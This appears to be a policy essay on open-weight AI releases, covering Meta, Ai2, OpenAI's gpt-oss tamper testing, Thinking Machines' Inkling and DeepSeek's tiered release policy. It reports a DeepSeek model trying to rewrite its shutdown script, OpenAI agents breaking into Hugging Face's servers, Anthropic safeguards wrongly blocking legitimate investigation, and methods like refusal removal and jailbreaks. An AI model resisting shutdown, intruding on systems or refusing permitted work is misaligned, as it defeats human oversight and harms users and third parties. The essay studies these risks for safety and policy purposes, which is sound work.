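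The evidence that Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons is also indirect. In a safety report dated 28 April, Meta (2026) concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its hosted assistant. This conclusion does not cover releasing the weights, and it does not show that Meta had considered releasing them and found it too dangerous.

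On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics processor. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports that Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Unlike the Llama licences, it does not restrict large competitors or list forbidden uses. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

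Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay of more than 6,000 words. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he opposed restricting foreign open models and said American ones should be the best in the world, which would require removing the hurdles they faced. He has also argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. These reasons are documented, but removing the hurdles would also benefit Meta. In Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, an analyst attributed the change to the market, where the cost of running AI had surged and companies wanted more control over their models. This explanation is plausible, but it is the analyst's interpretation.

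Meta now seems to sell access to its best models and give away others, rather than return to opening everything. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish the weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October it published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so people can use it privately, though not cheaply. But Meta's strongest models that month were those in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), which it offered through its API and its own coding product.

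According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta said that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify an open-weight model, and that the model met its release criteria. By then the company was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it may not have applied its April criteria.

### The open letter of July 2026

Between the releases of Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer, open weights became the subject of a political dispute. In July, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) named Nvidia's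 chief executive, Jensen Huang, as its leader.

Meta signed at the start. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline.

The signatories say open weights let organisations use advanced AI without paying the highest prices or depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their strongest argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

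Open-weight models can be useful when closed models block legitimate work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this case and also gives evidence against open weights. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated", the term for models whose refusals someone has removed, finds more than 8,000 entries.

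CBS also covers a test in which the security firm Mindgard got an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi 2.6, to give instructions for making chemical weapons. Mindgard manipulated the model's instructions without altering its weights, and people can trick hosted models in similar ways. But when a model's weights are open, its developer may never find out about the misuse. Anthropic, by contrast, detected and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

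### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, according to PPC Land (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

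Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains a model on huge numbers of a competitor's outputs. Whatever his motives, the limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's rivals.

He agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagrees that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to publication in general. It is a good reply to a letter whose security argument is mostly about software, but it does not refute that argument for software, where fixes are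 often quick.

The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June a US government order had restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality, and the company switched both off worldwide because it could not practically enforce the rule. Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered much the same capability. The signatories argue similarly that restrictions remove a model only from people who obey the rules. The comparison is fair on marginal risk, but a government that restricts a hosted model too late can still have it switched off, which is not possible with an open-weight model.

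The two sides disagree less about bans than the quarrel suggested, and more about when there is enough evidence to act. Amodei wants tests before release, while the signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is a weak policy because nobody can recall released weights. But a test that is the same for everyone could keep many open models off the market, because testers would have to assume that someone will remove the models' refusals. Amodei leaves open how strict the tests should be, and acknowledges they would need to be global, with China taking part.

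In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open weights are harder to control but argues that an American withdrawal would leave the world relying on Chinese models. He cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that is right, keeping a model closed gives defenders some months to prepare, and an American ban would not extend that time by much, since most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin wants the government to pay developers for open models that meet safety and performance standards. His proposal depends on finding safeguards that users can't easily remove.

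### Ai2's case for opening the data and code

Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, thinks that releasing weights alone is not enough. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, defends its practice of also releasing training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for its fully open models.

The best argument for releasing a model's training data and checkpoints is that some claims about the model are impossible to check without them. A model that does well on a standard test may have learned the subject, or its training data may have included paraphrased versions of the questions. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 to show that such paraphrases can make progress look greater than it is. Other researchers used Olmo models to check whether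 a model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date after which it should know nothing, matches the information it relies on. People who download only a model's weights have to trust its developer on these points.

The main objection is that a complete recipe also helps people who want to build something dangerous. Two students copied GPT-2 with the help of Grover's published code. If a developer protects a model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, publishing the rest lets a well-funded group add that material and train again. Ai2 does not discuss misuse in its essay. A developer could instead show the data only to vetted researchers, which would allow many of the same checks. But Ai2 also wants universities and smaller labs to build new models from what it publishes, which requires copying and changing the materials.

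## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling: testing a model before opening its weights

Releasing a model's weights lets people alter the model. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version retrained to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, ran a similar study in 2026 on its first open model, Inkling.

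Such tests have to come before release, because nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, with the hosted GPT-4o. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

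### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. These tests are the best-documented example of worst-case fine-tuning.

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers tested gpt-oss's abilities in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

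OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using the same reinforcement learning tools it uses to train its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training rewards the attempts that succeed.

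The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. They then trained it in each dangerous field. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mixture of public and internal datasets. The datasets included laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, because early experiments had shown that models lagged furthest behind human experts at spotting such errors.

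For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could again search the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions. They published only an outline of the training and kept the altered weights private.

OpenAI compared the altered model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals and added the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. This error was on the cautious side, because a fairer comparison would have made the release look less significant.

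### What the tests found

The researchers used four main biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
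| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Worse | Clearly better |

The Gryphon test shows the problem with testing only the released version. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert score. The altered model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. In four more tests run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model on average did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

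Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model's slight improvement on professional-level challenges could have been due to chance, and every version scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to link several steps into a complete attack, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points.

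Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases. It failed mainly because it managed time badly, handled tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches.

An attacker can also try many times. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone working on their own machines to find flaws in public code, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

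### From scores to a decision

OpenAI concluded from these results that gpt-oss was probably below High, since the altered version generally scored below o3, which was itself below High. It also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small amount of risk, since existing open models scored nearly as well on most of the biology tests. The researchers gave the comparison with open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

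They did not publish a score that would have stopped the release. They wrote that the results "contributed to" the decision, and that they also based the final judgement on threat models, safeguards and other evidence.

The comparison with o3 is more reassuring for hacking than for biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 was close to the High threshold in biology and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Because gpt-oss was close to o3, a modest error in the biology tests could have changed the conclusion. In hacking, all of OpenAI's models were still well below High.

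### What the outside reviewers changed

Before it finished the tests, OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review its method. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
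| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI implemented five of the urgent recommendations. It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on it. It added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, defined the imagined attacker's resources, and showed how scores changed when a model used more compute per question. It also reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so that readers could distinguish refusal from inability.

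OpenAI turned down most of the additional tests, two of the suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, and the one proposed safeguard, which METR had rated low priority. It explained its reasons to METR. OpenAI had also told reviewers to propose only work that it could finish in 14 business days, which ruled out evidence that would take longer to gather.

The partly addressed recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, was the most important for the release decision. OpenAI first replied that it made such judgements holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

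METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI had not asked it to. It did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of OpenAI's paper.

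In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made the decision under internal rules and without external oversight. They are right about the lack of external oversight if that means the power to stop a release. But METR's review improved the tests, and few developers of open models have published anything comparable.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

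Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, so it has a commercial reason to offer a model that people want to adapt. It withheld the weights of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had tested the model, and published them on 30 July.

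The next day the company explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it considers whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready for it. To judge safety, it looks at what harmful tasks the model can do, how accessible the model is and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. Readiness depends on everyone else's defences, such as whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress.

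When the decision to open a model's weights depends on the ecosystem, the right choice can change even if the model doesn't. A model that finds software flaws may be too risky to open today but acceptable once defenders have used it to repair their systems. Defenders need access to prepare, but each time a developer widens access, attackers may gain it too. Thinking Machines proposes to manage this by releasing models in stages, through monitored APIs, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders, and choosing at each stage "the most open option the evidence supports". A developer can test its own model in a few weeks, but it has no similar way to measure the readiness of every hospital or power company.

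Inkling was not a demanding test of this part of the policy. Because the model was behind the frontier, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models, and it examined this in three ways.

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The tests also covered general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with harmless requests that looked similar. The company reported that Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models on all of these tests.

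Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study that tested versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals, to estimate the most the model could do in weapons and hacking without safeguards. From all its evidence, the company concluded that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offered. But it found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and it advised developers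 to add their own filters instead of relying on refusals.

The model card gives this conclusion without any scores for biology or hacking. Its safety figures come from tests of how the published model responds to requests. On FORTRESS, for example, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial requests, against 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was also more cautious with harmless requests, scoring 55.1% against Inkling's 95.9%. These figures are useful to someone building a chatbot on Inkling, but they are little help in judging how dangerous the model would be if someone retrained it.

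The assessment should include accessibility, because a new model can add risk without being more capable than existing ones if more people can afford to run it. Inkling-Small's model card reports 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 77.6% for the larger Inkling. Yet a compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one high-end Nvidia processor, while the compressed version of Inkling needs at least four. Thinking Machines said it considered accessibility and reached the same conclusion for both models.

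### Does "no added risk" mean "safe to release"?

Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already public. But test scores can make models look equivalent when they are not, and they measure only what testers could get the models to do at the time.

Testers find only the abilities they can draw out of a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that they did not restore the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Any of these might have led them to underestimate gpt-oss. Weak testing undermines the claim that a model is below High more than the claim that it resembles its rivals, because the testers may have underestimated all the models by similar amounts. But the comparison also fails if one model is much easier to retrain than the others.

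The software around a model also improves after its release. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Better software for planning, remembering and dividing up work might correct some of these faults without any change to the weights. OpenAI tried simple versions of such software and gained little. The model's zero scores on the simulated networks also left some margin for error, though there was much less margin in biology.

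Attackers can also combine models, and average scores are a poor guide to what a combination can do. Suppose a harmful project requires four skills and an existing open model provides three of them. A new model is worse on average but provides the fourth. Comparing averages would show no added risk, although someone with both models could now complete the project. gpt-oss had its clearest lead over rival open models on TroubleshootingBench, which tests the kind of practical laboratory problem-solving that models do poorly. If lacking this skill is what holds attackers back, that result matters more than the near-ties on the other three tests.

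Hosted models can also be part of such a combination, because someone can break a harmful question into harmless-looking parts and put them to a closed model. To account for this, the OpenAI researchers used o3 without refusals as a rough upper limit on what an attacker might extract from the hosted version. They did not test gpt-oss in combination with other models, which they listed among the methods that might have raised its scores.

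The comparison also has the "boiling frog" problem, as do DeepSeek's three levels for releasing weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. A developer who finds "no added risk" compared with GLM-5.3 has shown much less than OpenAI did in August 2025.

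Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI tried to do so by comparing its model with one below High, although the threshold was secret. Thinking Machines wrote that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", but its published conclusion about Inkling is still a comparison with other open models. That comparison was probably enough for a model like Inkling, which was behind several others that anyone could already download, but it would not be enough for the strongest open model.

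### How often developers run such tests

Özcan and colleagues write that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complains more broadly that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it had kept this commitment. The gpt-oss study is the clearest example of OpenAI keeping it.

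In a RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluations miss risks specific to open weights because developers designed them for closed models. They propose four criteria, PE1 to PE4, for evaluations in proportion to those risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met all four criteria and most met none.

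The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, and many may be too weak to need elaborate tests. But a developer that has not tested altered versions of its model has little basis for saying that the release is safe. Stephen Casper, who worked on the RAND review, also led the 2026 paper on open technical problems. There, he and his colleagues call tests under tampering necessary for judging the real-world risk of open weights. They also say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make harmful retraining take more work.

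### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising way to make retraining harder is to filter the training data. The developer uses software to find and remove documents about, say, dangerous pathogens before training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models with about seven billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material on dangerous biology. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, while their general knowledge of biology hardly changed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

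The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text about biological risks. The models improved but, according to O'Brien's summary, still performed well below the unfiltered ones. This makes filtering far more durable than unlearning.

The filtered models could still use dangerous material that a user supplied. A second technique, circuit breaking, helped prevent this by training a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with looking up documents. This is a serious limit for models that can search the web. In OpenAI's biology tests, the browser was one of the main sources of improvement. Filtering may still help against novices, who would have to know what to look for and recognise it when they found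 it.

The gpt-oss models show how a weaker filter can fail. OpenAI filtered their training data for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and then compared them. The two performed about equally well in biology. The researchers saw one possible upside, that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

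Halving a very large collection may still leave a model plenty to learn from, which could explain the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. We can't be sure, because developers who report filtering do not describe their methods, according to a blog post on that study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on the details of the filter.

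*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens from training data, so that a developer need not discard a whole document because of one passage. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering slowed learning about medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry people most are far larger.

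Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities, so legitimate users such as vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge as terrorists. Anthropic has worked on confining such knowledge to a part of the weights that a developer can remove. In principle, a company could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted scientists.

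Filtering suits biology better than it suits hacking because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is specialised. A developer can remove detailed material on pathogens and still have a model that explains cells, genetics and ordinary medicine. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left the genomes of some viruses out of its training data. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best on whole technical fields. It does not give lasting protection against simple tendencies, such as writing toxic text, and it does not reliably remove very narrow scientific topics.

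Hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming and defence. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, so removing that knowledge would also make the model worse at security work. A filter that removed only explicit hacking instructions wouldn't remove the ability to read code, plan and use tools. Those abilities were most of what gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's tests, and developers deliberately improve them because customers pay for them.

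## DeepSeek's three levels for releasing weights

OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models with other developers' open models before publishing weights, but neither had a public rule for how much the comparison should count. DeepSeek has since published one. Its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December 2026, makes the checks before a release depend on how the new model compares with its rivals.

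DeepSeek offers hosted access to its models and publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosted access and the release of weights now need separate approvals. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model without ever publishing its weights, though Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) says the company has not named any model it plans to keep closed.

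### What each level requires

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. OpenAI did not include this risk among the dangerous abilities it considered for gpt-oss. Zhao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies itself, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own.

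DeepSeek tests each model in all four areas, then asks in order what the model can do, whether it tends to use that ability, and whether the safeguards available for the planned form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer can differ between a hosted model and published weights, which is why the approvals are separate.

DeepSeek also gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the frontier, meaning the leading closed models available through an API. The table combines the accounts from ChinaTechNews and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

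| Level | The model's ability in one area | To offer it on DeepSeek's servers | To publish its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval | The same, plus tests without DeepSeek's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
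| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient, documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is the point at which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that point and the risk that remains after safeguards. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek cannot show a large enough margin for an L3 model, it can delay releasing the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

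The levels depend on each area separately, so a mediocre overall ranking cannot excuse a dangerous skill. A model that is average at mathematics and general knowledge may still be the best open model at breaking into networks. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, and when regulations change significantly or new needs arise.

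### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Alder and wants to publish its weights. Testers give each model one score out of 100 in biology and one in cyber. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek's real assessments rely on more than one number.)

| Area | Alder | Strongest open model | Frontier | Alder's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 55 | 62 | 80 | L1 |
| Cyber | 64 | 50 | 78 | L2 |

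In biology, Alder is weaker than a model people can already download, so the standard assessment is enough. In cyber, it scores 14 points above the best open model and 14 points below the frontier. DeepSeek therefore has to analyse how close Alder comes to the red lines for cyberattacks, add safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval. The cyber result delays the release of the whole model because DeepSeek cannot release the model's biology capabilities separately.

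Now suppose another company publishes an open model that scores 70 in cyber while the committee is still considering Alder. Alder's 64 is below the new reference, so its cyber level falls from L2 to L1, even though the model hasn't changed and is as useful to a criminal as before. DeepSeek can then publish the weights after a standard assessment, without the red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

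### What follows from using rivals as the threshold

An unchanged model's level can fall in this way but will hardly ever rise. Let *m* be the model's score in one area, *o* the score of the strongest open model and *f* the frontier score. The model is at L1 if *m* < *o*, at L2 if *o* ≤ *m* < *f*, and at L3 if *m* ≥ *f*. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, *o* only goes up, and *f* rarely goes down. The model's level would rise only if testers found a better way to draw out its abilities, or found that they had overrated its rivals.

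The same arithmetic applies when several companies release models in turn. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 in cyber, and each new release scores six points higher than the last. After five releases, the strongest open model scores 80, which is above the initial frontier score of 78. DeepSeek could now treat a model scoring 79 as L1, even though no company took a large step.

DeepSeek's policy offers some protection against this, because an L2 release needs a red-line analysis and the red lines stay fixed when a rival publishes something. If every developer in the series made an honest analysis, one of them should eventually stop. But DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest open model in the world, regardless of who made it or how carefully. If one developer does no analysis and releases a model that crosses a red line, that model can become the new reference. DeepSeek's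 next model might then fall under L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis. Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. That general rule still applies at L1, but the policy calls for less scrutiny there.

The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too, even when a rival's new model is only hosted. Suppose a model scores 80 in cyber when the frontier is 78, so it is at L3 and DeepSeek must document a safety margin before publishing its weights. Then an American company launches a hosted model that scores 90. DeepSeek's model falls to L2, and DeepSeek can publish its weights without documenting a margin. When a rival publishes weights, DeepSeek can at least argue that attackers already have something as good. The launch of a hosted model is a poor reason to relax the rules on weights, because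 attackers can't download it.

Drift can also make the policy stricter in one respect. As open models catch up with closed ones, the range of L2 scores narrows. If the strongest open model scored 77 and the frontier stood at 78, a model scoring 76 would be at L1 and one scoring 78 at L3. Whether DeepSeek had to prove a safety margin would then depend on a two-point difference, which is easily within the error of most tests.

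The gap also affects how long a developer has to wait for the rules to loosen. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, as in the estimate Hedlin cited, a new L2 model in cyber should fall to L1 within about seven months without any work by its developer. The wait does some good because defenders can use the time, but it ends when a competitor publishes a comparable open model, whether or not defenders have done anything.

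### Why a developer might still compare

Despite these faults, one reasonable argument for DeepSeek's approach is that it considers marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already public. A rule that ignored this could keep DeepSeek's weaker models closed for years while criminals used another developer's stronger model.

Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute judgements. Nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a real ability to help a terrorist, but a developer can run two models through the same test and see which does better. Once the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the comparison, which they can't do with a judgement that a company's experts made in a meeting.

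The levels also let the committee spend most of its time on the models that need it, such as the first open model to do something new. A small model that is behind its competitors in every area goes through quickly. Since the references change as the field advances, DeepSeek does not have to rewrite its thresholds every few months.

These are good reasons to use a comparison when deciding how closely to examine a model, but weaker reasons to let it decide whether to examine the red lines at all. The strongest version of the marginal-risk argument also depends on time, because an ability that has been public for a year is less dangerous if defenders have spent that year preparing. In the example, the rival's model may have been out for only a day. DeepSeek could address part of the problem by counting an open model as a reference only after several months, or by requiring a red-line analysis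 for any model that would have been at L2 a year earlier.

Other proposals use standards that don't change when a rival releases a model. Meta's 2026 framework compares what people can do with a model's help to what they could do without general-purpose AI, and Özcan and colleagues would open models according to their demonstrated safety. Both are difficult to apply because someone has to decide how much help is too much or how much safety is enough, and then accept the disadvantages of withholding a model when a similar one is free to download.

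Any standard based on comparison also gives the developer a reason to test its own model badly. If DeepSeek's testers got a cyber score of only 48 from Alder when a determined attacker could get 64, Alder would be at L1 from the start. Testing rivals thoroughly has the same effect, because it raises the reference scores. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models erred in the safer direction.

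### Testing without the filters

When DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it will test the model with the filters on its servers switched off. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside test a week before the policy came out, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted version would have understated how often the model does this.

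DeepSeek commissioned that evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. They agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These are better terms than METR had for its account of gpt-oss, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. But Concordia has some connection to the policy, since DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

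Switching off the filters is a much weaker test than worst-case fine-tuning because it leaves in place the refusals DeepSeek trained into the weights. If DeepSeek runs only this test, it will measure the published model but not the altered versions that appear online soon afterwards.

This also affects the second of DeepSeek's three questions, about what the model tends to do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that DeepSeek asks it because a model that can deceive people may show no inclination to do so. That distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose tendencies only DeepSeek can change. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can train a harmless tendency into a harmful one, so DeepSeek should rely little on a model's good behaviour when deciding whether to publish its weights.

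### The committee, the red lines and the margin

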